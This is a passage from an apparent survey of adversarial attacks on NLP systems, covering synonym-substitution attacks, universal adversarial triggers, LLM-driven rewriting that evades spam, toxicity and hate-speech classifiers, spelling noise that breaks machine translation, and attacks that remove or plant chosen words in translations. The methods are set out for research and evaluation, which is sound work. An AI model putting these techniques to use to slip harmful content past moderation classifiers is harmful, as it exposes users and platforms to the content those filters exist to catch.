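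The same study casts doubt on comparisons between attacks, because it found that TextFooler's higher reported success rates than an older attack came from looser constraints. The older attack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts. Under identical constraints, its search did slightly better than TextFooler's, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

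Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, were even more critical, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. They showed crowd workers single substitutions with a few words of context. Even for TextFooler, which did best of the four attacks they tested, only 24% of the substitutions scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. All the substitutions in a text need to be acceptable, so if each has an independent 24% chance, a text with three has a chance of 0.24³, or 1.4%. Their estimate applies this reasoning to the number of words each attack usually changes. The substitutions are not really independent, but they argue that, if anything, assuming independence overestimates how often the attacks preserve the meaning.

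However, they also think Morris and colleagues' thresholds are too strict, because workers accepted some substitutions with lower similarity scores. The success rates of 5% to 15% may therefore leave out some valid attacks.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause. In "I highly recommend it", the verb could become "commend" but not "urge", which is a synonym of "recommend" in another sense. The attack PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet without checking the sense, and 75.4% of its 26,600 substitutions were synonyms of the wrong sense. In the embeddings that TextFooler uses, only about one of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, on average, was a WordNet synonym in any sense. This is a strict test, since a word can be a fair substitute without being a WordNet synonym. Chiang and Lee also found that the grammar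 checker misses most wrong verb forms, so even the examples that pass the strict rules may contain errors.

Still, an adversarial example only needs a known correct answer, and a review can lose some of its meaning and remain negative. Li and colleagues asked people to label texts that BERT-Attack had altered. On IMDB, human accuracy was 91% for original reviews and 85% for altered ones, while BERT's accuracy under the attack was 11.4%, so most of BERT's apparent errors were real. On MultiNLI, where a single word can decide the answer, human accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, so the objection is stronger there.

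Some later attacks were designed to make better substitutions from the start. One of them is HydraText, from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021). Volunteers gave 77.78% of its altered film reviews the same label as the originals, at least 10% more than for the rival attacks. But in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine attacks, and the changes still affected how people understood the texts.

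### Universal triggers

TextFooler and BERT-Attack start again for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched instead for one short phrase that misleads a model on most inputs. They chose a wrong label *ỹ* and looked for the phrase *t* that gives the lowest average loss for that label when it stands in front of the texts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

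$$\min_t \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J(t\,x_k,\,\tilde{y})$$

Unlike HotFlip, which raises the loss for the correct label, the trigger search lowers the loss for a wrong one. It starts by putting a placeholder phrase such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch, and computes the gradient at each position of the phrase, averaged over the batch. It then uses this average gradient in HotFlip's flip estimate to shortlist the words that should lower the loss most. The search runs the model on these candidates, keeps the best phrases and repeats the process on new batches until the phrase stops changing. Although the search needs white-box access to the model, anyone can paste the finished phrase into a text without such access.

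Wallace and colleagues excluded openly positive and negative words from their triggers for sentiment analysis, since adding "amazing" would be a trivial way to make a review look positive. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut an LSTM's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

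On SNLI, adding one word to the start of the second sentence made models fail on almost every example where that sentence follows from the first. "Nobody" reduced one model's accuracy on these examples from 89.49% to 0.03%, and that of another model, which the search had not used, from 90.88% to 0.50%. "Championship" also brought all three tested models below 1%, although it doesn't negate the sentence. The failures therefore don't depend on a word like "nobody", which arguably changes what the sentence claims and so makes the right answer unclear.

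Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data. They measured how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would by chance, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradictions. They could then pick effective triggers from the dataset without consulting a model. For example, "no" reduced one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. On pairs that really were contradictions, triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the models take shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, and a fixed trigger cannot add shared words to every pair.

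For SQuAD, they put a target answer inside the trigger and searched for the words around it, with a separate trigger for each type of question. Unlike a distractor sentence, the trigger did not have to be grammatical. The one for "when" questions began "; its time about january 2014". An attack succeeded only if the system returned exactly the target answer. The search used a system called BiDAF, and the other three columns show how well the triggers worked on systems not used in the search.

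| Question | Target answer | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | donald trump | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | january 2014 | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | new york | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Why | a violent phrase | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |

Replacing "new york" with "los angeles", without a new search, raised the success rate on BiDAF from 46.7% to 49.2%. Wallace and colleagues also cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the "why" questions. In this case of over-stability, BiDAF seems to select answers largely by whether they are the right type and appear in a familiar setting, and the rest of the question often has too little influence to change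 the result.

Nonsense phrases are easy to filter out, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that fool classifiers and look natural to human readers. Other researchers later used related search methods to attack the safety training of language models.

### Language models as classifiers

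Many people now classify texts by asking a large language model for the label, but commercial services often return only the model's written answer, without the probabilities that TextFooler and BERT-Attack need. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) instead asked the model for several guesses at the label, each with a confidence rating from "lowest" to "highest", and combined the ratings into a rough probability for each label. Their attack tries synonyms for up to five words of a text and keeps a substitution if the stated confidence in the current label falls.

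They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded on 19.73% of film-review sentences, against 9.73% for the best earlier attack that sees only the label. It succeeded on 30.74% of AG's News items, against 26.71%, and on 45.67% of the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, against 29.67%. It also needed fewer queries, averaging about 26 per successful attack on the film reviews, against 83 for the best earlier attack.

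These rates are much lower than TextFooler's, but the budget is also smaller, so they do not prove that language models are more robust. The highest rate may also be due more to the model than to the attack, because Llama-3-8B answered only 60% of the StrategyQA questions correctly before the attack, and its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. As with earlier attacks, the substitutions can also change the meaning. In one published example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", which is not good English and no longer clearly praise.

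Attackers can also use a language model to rewrite the whole text. In the main attack from *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), one model generates an explanation for the classifier's label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds. The table gives the attack's success rates against two models from 2024.

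| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.51% | 63.54% |
| A second spam dataset | 47.36% | 61.28% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 86.00% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 98.88% |
| False political statements | 65.48% | 100.00% |

For comparison, Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model adds typing errors, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without such guidance. It never succeeded on more than 1.15% of the texts. Random-looking noise is evidently no longer enough to fool these models on such tasks.

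However, the high success rates depend on the similarity check. If a rewrite of a hateful message leaves out the hate, the classifier is right not to flag it. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to spam rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o for the check instead. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and checker, the main attack still succeeded against Llama-3-70B on 53.13% of the spam text messages and 93.10% of the hate speech.

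*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that look up evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and may query the system up to ten times per claim. Whole-sentence rewrites succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against three modern systems built on language models, and on 97.02% against an older system that finds evidence by matching words.

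Word- and character-level attacks such as TextFooler succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven. The older attacks need probabilities that these systems do not output, so they had to be developed on substitute models and then transferred to the targets, while the rewriting attack could use the target's verdicts to refine its instructions. Without that refinement, the rewriting attack still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims, so the rewriting itself probably accounts for much of the difference.

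## Spelling noise that breaks machine translation

A translation system has to render every word, so each misspelling can cause an error, whereas a classifier can misread several words and still choose the right label for the text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much damage misspellings do to translation. Their model-independent attack alters the source text by simple rules and random choice. Unlike HotFlip, it doesn't search for the most harmful edit, so its results are further from a worst case.

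### Four synthetic noises and a list of real mistakes

The synthetic noises do the following to the word "noise":

| Noise | Result | Rule | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | nosie | Two neighbouring letters change places, but never the first or last letter | Four letters or more |
| Scrambled middle | nisoe | All letters except the first and last go into random order | Four letters or more |
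| Full scramble | iones | All letters go into random order | All |
| Keyboard typo | noide | One letter becomes a neighbour on the keyboard | All |

The idea of scrambling only the middle letters came from a popular internet text claiming that people can read a word as long as its first and last letters are in place.

Belinkov and Bisk also wanted real mistakes. They had no collection of misspelled texts with translations, so they built a lookup table of recorded errors for each language. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, where each correction shows the mistake it replaced. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both kinds of source. The program replaces each word in a sentence with one of its recorded errors, chosen at random, and leaves words with no recorded error unchanged. The German table has only 1,344 words, but they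 make up 40% of the test text. The French and Czech tables cover 41% and 51% of their test texts.

The synthetic noises change a large share of the text. They alter nearly every word they can, and one typo in a five-letter word changes 20% of its letters. HotFlip, by contrast, changed about 4% of the characters in a news item.

### The loss in translation quality

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that translate into English, using transcripts of TED talks:

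- charCNN uses filters to compute a vector for each word from its letters, like the news classifier that HotFlip attacked. Belinkov and Bisk trained this system themselves.
- char2char reads and writes single characters and has no separate representation of words.
- Nematus, a toolkit behind several top entries in translation competitions, reads tokens, which are also called subword units.

The table gives their BLEU scores.

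| Source language | System | Clean | Adjacent swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German | Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
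| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

A score of 0.61 means the output shares almost nothing with the reference translation. Scrambling the middle of each word did about as much harm as a single swap, and the French charCNN scored 9.71 on the scrambled text.

Each type of noise changes a different share of the words, so comparing the columns does not fairly rank the noises. Typos and full scrambling affect words of every length, while swaps leave short words such as "der" and "und" unchanged. Natural errors leave about half of the words or more intact, so their higher scores do not show that real mistakes are easier to translate.

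Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, varied the share of words with errors. They used natural errors from the same kinds of source to test a newer translator that also builds its word vectors from letters. Its German BLEU score was 34.20 on clean text, 32.73 with errors in 2.4% of the words, 27.93 with errors in 9.7% and 12.49 with errors in 39%. Across German, French and Czech, the score fell by between 0.4 and 0.7 points for each 1% of words with an error.

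Real texts usually contain few errors. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts contain errors. At that rate, the translation model of Karpukhin and colleagues would lose little more than one BLEU point. Ordinary users would therefore rarely have seen anything like the collapse that Belinkov and Bisk reported from their stress test.

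Human readers still handle scrambled text much better than machine translation systems do. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version of the scrambled internet text to a native speaker who had never seen it, and the speaker translated it without trouble. char2char produced repeated statements that Cambridge University was one of the most important features of Cambridge University. Nematus copied most of the scrambled German into its translation, and charCNN output the phrase "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

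A test with one reader and one text is weak evidence, but Belinkov and Bisk also cite a 2006 experiment in which jumbled letters slowed readers by only 11%. The comparison between people and machines is weaker when all the letters in a word are scrambled, because people often find those words hard to read too.

### Why a small change does so much damage

A filter in charCNN responds to particular sequences of six letters, but three-letter sequences are enough to show the problem. "Noise" contains noi, ois and ise, while "nosie" contains nos, osi and sie, so a single swap removes all three original sequences. The typo "noide" keeps one of them, noi. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that typos are harmful for another reason, because the new letter breaks patterns the system has learned to rely on.

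Subword systems have a different weakness: they split a misspelled word into short pieces that rarely appeared together in their training data. Peters and Martins measured this splitting in a later English-to-French system, which averaged 1.25 pieces per word on clean English and 2.71 on English with keyboard typos.

Belinkov and Bisk therefore tried a model that ignores the order of letters. Their meanChar model represents a word by the average of its letters' embeddings:

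$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of letters and *e*(*c*ᵢ) is the embedding of the *i*-th letter. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all get the same vector. A typo that replaces s with d in "noise" changes the vector by (*e*(d) − *e*(s))/5, and a model trained on clean text has never learned which word the new vector stands for.

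| Source language | Clean or scrambled | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| German | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| Czech | 3.73 | 2.06 | 3.25 |

On fully scrambled French, meanChar scored 34.26 BLEU and charCNN 1.71. On clean text, meanChar scored lower than charCNN, by about eight points in French and seven in German, and it handled typos even worse than charCNN. It also failed on clean Czech text, possibly because Czech words have many endings.

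A model can ignore letter order and still translate French and German fairly well, even though some words become identical. In English, "form" and "from" would have the same vector. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied the milder case in which the first and last letters stay in place. He proposed that few English words become identical this way, and that those few tend to appear in such different contexts that a model can easily tell them apart. He also trained versions of BERT from scratch on clean and on scrambled Wikipedia text, and scrambling did less harm than he had expected. MeanChar makes more words identical than this milder scrambling does, including pairs such as "was" and "saw".

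### What real misspellings look like

Tolerating scrambled letters or typos would not solve the problem of natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors by hand. Of these, 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", where the final d and t sound the same. Another 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and extra letters. The sample is small, so these shares are rough, but it shows a clear gap in the four synthetic noises, none of which can change a word's length or account for how it sounds.

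Some of the natural errors are also real words. One published example is "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees), and the French errors include many homophones. A reader can usually tell from the sentence which word the writer meant, but a spell-checker that only compares words with a dictionary will miss these errors.

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether a spell-checker could solve the problem. They used Google Translate to translate texts with natural errors, then ran Google's spell-checker on the texts, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it found, and translated the texts again.

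| Source language | Clean | With natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell-checker recovered about a sixth of the loss in French and a third in German, where it often had only one suggestion. For Czech words it often listed many endings. The right ending depends on the grammar of the whole sentence, so the first suggestion was often wrong, and the corrected Czech text scored slightly lower than the uncorrected text. A person choosing from the suggestions would have done better than this automatic procedure.

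### How newer systems cope

Machine translation systems have become much more robust since 2018. Peters and Martins compared four systems from different stages of this development. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained on one language pair, as the systems of 2018 were. NLLB is a model with 3.3 billion parameters that translates between 202 languages. Tower is a language model with seven billion parameters, adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general chat model from OpenAI.

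They added one kind of noise at a time to between 10% and 100% of the words. To score the output they used COMET, a neural network that rates a translation by comparing it with the source and a reference. They then fitted a straight line to the scores to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for German to English:

| System | Clean score | Adjacent swap | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard typo |
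|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | −65.80 | −54.17 | −35.17 | −64.46 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | −18.20 | −16.51 | −4.02 | −20.17 |
| Tower | 89.62 | −28.54 | −19.34 | −4.13 | −29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | −4.36 | −6.55 | −1.36 | −9.17 |

The four systems score within 1.4 points of each other on clean text, so a standard test would have shown almost none of the difference. The 2018 finding still holds for OPUS, but no longer for GPT-3.5 (now long out of date) when it translates from German. When translating from Korean, GPT-3.5 would lose 20.89 points from swaps.

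The reason for the improvement is unclear. None of the three open systems was trained specifically to be robust to noise. Model size and the number of languages may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, suffered nearly as much from swaps as OPUS did, while a version of NLLB of about the same size as M2M did almost as well as the larger NLLB. The newer systems may also have become more robust by learning from web text that contained many misspellings.

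The same trend holds for natural noise. Peters and Martins translated social media posts from English into German, both as written and after people had corrected the spelling. About 7% of the English words were non-standard. The posts had no reference translations, so a neural network estimated the quality of the output. Leaving the errors in lowered the estimated score by 6.54 points for OPUS and only 1.15 for GPT-3.5.

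Scores on such texts need some caution because it isn't always clear what a good translation would be. A translator could turn "sooo good" into standard German or stretch the German word in the same way. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (*When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard*, 2026) compared the instructions given to human translators for four collections of user-written text and found that the right choice depends on how standard the output should be.

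Spell-checking has become less useful as translators have improved. When at least half of the English words contained synthetic errors, a large neural corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, which contain few misspellings, this corrector and a simpler one each lowered the scores of all four systems by at least one point.

### Which errors still matter

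Keyboard typos remain among the most harmful of the simple errors. They hurt NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5 more than any other noise in the German test. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 language models on French classification and multiple-choice tasks, and also found that typos did more harm than missing accents or apostrophes. With up to 10% of the words altered, these errors lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

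Higher noise levels still seriously damage translation. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated typing mistakes using each language's keyboard layout and compared them with real edits from Wikipedia. The table gives the average translation scores of the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for English, German, French and Hindi.

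| Error rate | Simulated typos | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 29.68 | 22.47 |

As in 2018, simulated errors are a poor substitute for real ones. The two columns hardly differ at a rate of 10%, but at 70% the Wikipedia edits do far more harm. Part of the gap, however, arises because some of these edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which no translator could be expected to undo.

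Even so, Gemma's score fell by only 20% when the rate of Wikipedia edits rose from 10% to 40%. Karpukhin and colleagues' translator lost 55% of its German score over almost the same range. The languages and test texts differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Gemma 3 was less robust at school mathematics than at translation. When the rate of Wikipedia edits rose from 10% to 70%, its mathematics score fell by 69%, from 53.30 to 16.40, while its translation score fell by 36%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simpler tasks.

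They also found that the Gemma models cope better with typos when translating from English than when translating into it. Belinkov and Bisk tested only the harder direction, into English, with errors in the French, German or Czech source text. Models probably tolerate errors best in the language they have seen most, which for most language models is English.

### Scrambled words

All three of the 2018 systems trained only on clean text failed on the scrambled internet text, but later language models can read such text far better. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) asked language models to restore scrambled sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. Even when the letters of every word were fully scrambled, GPT-4 removed 95% of the difference between the scrambled sentence and the original, measured in single-character edits.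 Most of the other models did much worse when the first and last letters were moved too.

GPT-4 could also work with scrambled text without restoring it first. Fully scrambling the questions in a set of mathematics problems lowered its accuracy only from 66.93% to 64.17%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.76% to 29.92%.

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, studied how three Llama 3 models process words with scrambled letters. They scrambled some of the inner letters of long words, changing "relationship" to "relatinioshp", for example, and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions at each layer. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the model had fully recovered the word. The vectors were unrelated in the first layer and grew more alike in later layers. The final similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about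 0.5 when all of them were.

Replacing all the surrounding words with blanks made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the letters of the word itself, whereas people use the context when the letters are not enough. But they tested only words of at least ten letters, which rarely have an anagram. Their experiment therefore does not cover errors such as "form" for "from", which a model can only detect from the context.

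## Removing or planting a chosen word in a translation

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, and Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The photograph added to the suspicion because attackers had used bulldozers before. The police released him after questioning him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017).

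This was an accident, not an attack, and its exact cause is unclear. Magid points out that the two Arabic phrases differ by one letter, but commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) disagreed about which word the system had confused with the greeting. Facebook apologised without giving a cause, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

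In their 2018 study of translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a case in which "good morning" was translated as "attack them". They considered this far worse than "fish bicycle" would have been, although both are completely wrong. They therefore designed attacks that remove a chosen word from a translation or replace it with another.

### Changing the loss

A translation system writes one word at a time and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each step. The loss for a whole translation is the sum of the losses for its words, and an attack that maximises this sum makes the translation worse in no particular direction. To remove a word *y*ₜ, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep only that word's loss and maximise it. To plant a new word *y*ₜ′ in its place, they minimise the loss for the new word:

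$$\text{remove: } \max_{x'} J(x', y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{plant: } \min_{x'} J(x', y_{t'})$$

Here *x*′ is the altered source text. The attacker estimates the effect of each flip with HotFlip as before, but to plant a word, the attacker looks for the flip estimated to lower the loss most.

The attacks can replace, insert, delete or swap characters, changing up to 20% of the text. Removing a word uses a greedy search. Planting one is harder and uses a beam search with a width of 5. As in HotFlip, edits may not produce a vocabulary word, so the attacks cannot turn "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked).

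### Measuring success

An ideal attack would change the chosen word and leave the rest of the translation alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare three texts: the system's original translation *T*, its translation after the attack *T*ₐ, and an ideal altered translation *T*ₚ. For planting, *T*ₚ is the original translation with the new word in place of the old one. For removal, a symbol for an unknown word takes its place. The attack succeeds if

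$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_a)}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

With a higher α, more of the sentence must survive. The attack must also have removed or planted the word, because the ratio is highest when the translation does not change at all.

In one example, the German source introduces Dr. Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. Even before the attack, the system translated this poorly, as "he's a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist." The attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the output became "he's a brick maker and a psychopath." Ideally, the attack would have produced "he's a wizard maker and a psychopath's psychopath."

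Ebrahimi and colleagues do not give the ratio for this example, but it can be calculated from the full sentences. In the table, "'s", the dash and the final full stop count as words.

| Share of matching sequences | Ideal translation | Translation after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 15/17 | 13/15 |
| Two words | 12/16 | 10/14 |
| Three words | 11/15 | 8/13 |
| Four words | 10/14 | 6/12 |
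| Penalty for short output | 1 | 0.875 |
| BLEU with the original translation | 76.7 | 57.8 |

The ratio is 57.8/76.7, or about 0.75, so the attack succeeds at α = 0.7 and fails at α = 0.8. It loses points for changing "wizard" to "brick", although both words are wrong, and for avoiding the clumsy repetition.

### When gradients help

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a system that translates TED talks into English. Like Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, which does the same task, it builds word vectors from letters. They first tried only to degrade the translation, making one edit in every word. The table gives the BLEU scores after edits chosen using gradients and after random edits.

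| Edit | French (gradient / random) | German (gradient / random) | Czech (gradient / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Without an attack, the systems score roughly 38, 32 and 26. All the edits ruin the translation, and random swaps do slightly more damage than chosen ones in German and Czech. The gradient helps most with flips, where the attack can use any letter of the alphabet. Because even random edits break these systems, Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks with a specific goal are a better test.

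When the goal was to remove a word, the gradient made much more difference.

| Source language | Characters changed (gradient / random) | Queries (gradient / random) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 / 7.7 | 2,300 / 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 / 6.5 | 1,900 / 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 / 5.3 | 1,200 / 6,100 |

The character counts include only attacks that removed the word, regardless of what else changed in the sentence. The query counts appear to be totals for a test set of about 1,100 sentences, which would be two queries per French sentence for the gradient attack and eight for random edits. The gradient attack saved little time, however, because it also has to compute and sort gradients. As with classifiers, random edits are a weak baseline, and a better black-box attack might close much of the gap.

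Planting a word succeeded far less often than removing one. The systems have vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words, most of which are very unlikely at any given point in a sentence, so Ebrahimi and colleagues chose replacements by how highly the system ranked them at that point. The gradient attack again did better than random edits when the replacement was the system's second choice. When it was the hundredth choice, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

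Unlikely words also require much larger edits. To turn "feminist" into "ruin", the model's second most likely word, the attack changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", which a German reader could still recognise. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the hundredth most likely word, it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". Nobody could read that as "competition", so it is hard to say what the correct translation would be. These results do not show that an attacker could turn a harmless greeting into any threat they chose.

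### Seq2Sick: planting words anywhere

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, made planting easier by letting the new word appear anywhere in the output. At each output position *t*, the system gives every word *y* a score *z*ₜ⁽ʸ⁾ and, in the simplest case, writes the word with the highest score. For a keyword *k*, the loss is

$$L = \min_t \, \max\Big(-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \ne k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big)$$

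The difference in scores shows how far the keyword is behind the highest-scoring other word at position *t*. If the other word scores 8 and the keyword 5 at one position, and 6 and 5.5 at another, the attack works on the second, where the gap is only 0.5. Once the keyword leads by ε, the loss stops falling. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and excludes any position where a keyword already appears.

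Seq2Sick changes whole words and considers every position in the source at once. It uses gradients to adjust the word embeddings, then moves each one to the nearest embedding of a real word. A penalty on the size of the change to each embedding leaves most words unchanged, and another keeps the embeddings close to those of real words. The search has to move to real words throughout. When Cheng and colleagues did so only at the end, in a test on text summarisation, the attack failed on all 100 texts.

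They tested Seq2Sick on 500 short English sentences, with 11.5 words on average, and a system that translates them into German.

| German keywords to plant | Success rate | Source words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

To plant three keywords, the attack rewrites nearly half the sentence. Its success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack with a similar goal, which planted a keyword in more than 75% of translations and outperformed Seq2Sick.

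However, Seq2Sick can change the meaning of the source sentence, which is a serious problem. In one published example, the attack tried to plant "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) by changing "Two men wearing swim trunks jump" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes", so a correct German translation should now mention a dog. Cheng and colleagues checked meaning on the summarisation task by running a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and the predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2% of them. But this check can miss changes in meaning, since replacing swimming trunks with a dog would not change the sentiment.

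### Whether the correct translation has changed

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack on a translation system should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. They measure the first with *s*, the similarity between the original and altered source, and the second with *d*, the share of its original score that the translation loses. If an attack lowers a translation's score from 60 to 45, *d* is 0.25. An attack counts as successful if *s* + *d* is more than 1, meaning that it has damaged the output more than the source.

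For both measurements they recommend chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words. On altered French sentences, its correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.586, against 0.415 for BLEU. They then replaced up to three words per sentence by gradient, under different restrictions. These are the results for a French-to-English system that reads whole words, on a scale where success means a sum above 100:

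| Allowed replacements | Example for "Pourquoi" (why) | Source similarity | Relative fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | construisant (building) | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| The 10 words with the nearest embeddings | interrogez (interrogate) | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| The same word with letters swapped | Puorquoi | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

Only letter swaps consistently passed the test across languages and systems. A character-based score favours them, and within this group its correlation with human ratings was only 0.383. But the unrestricted attack clearly gets much of its effect by changing the sentence's meaning. For planted words, Michel and colleagues suggest also checking that the source does not contain a translation of the keyword.

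Wu, Liu and colleagues ran this kind of check on English-to-Chinese translation in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* (2024). They used a bilingual dictionary to find the English equivalents of the target words. A planted word was invalid if the attack had added its equivalent to the source, and a removed word was invalid if the attack had deleted its equivalent. Targeted Flips, in the table, is an attack that Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song published in 2020. The last column is calculated from the other two.

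| Goal | Attack | Reported success | Invalid share of successes | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler, adapted to use gradients | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
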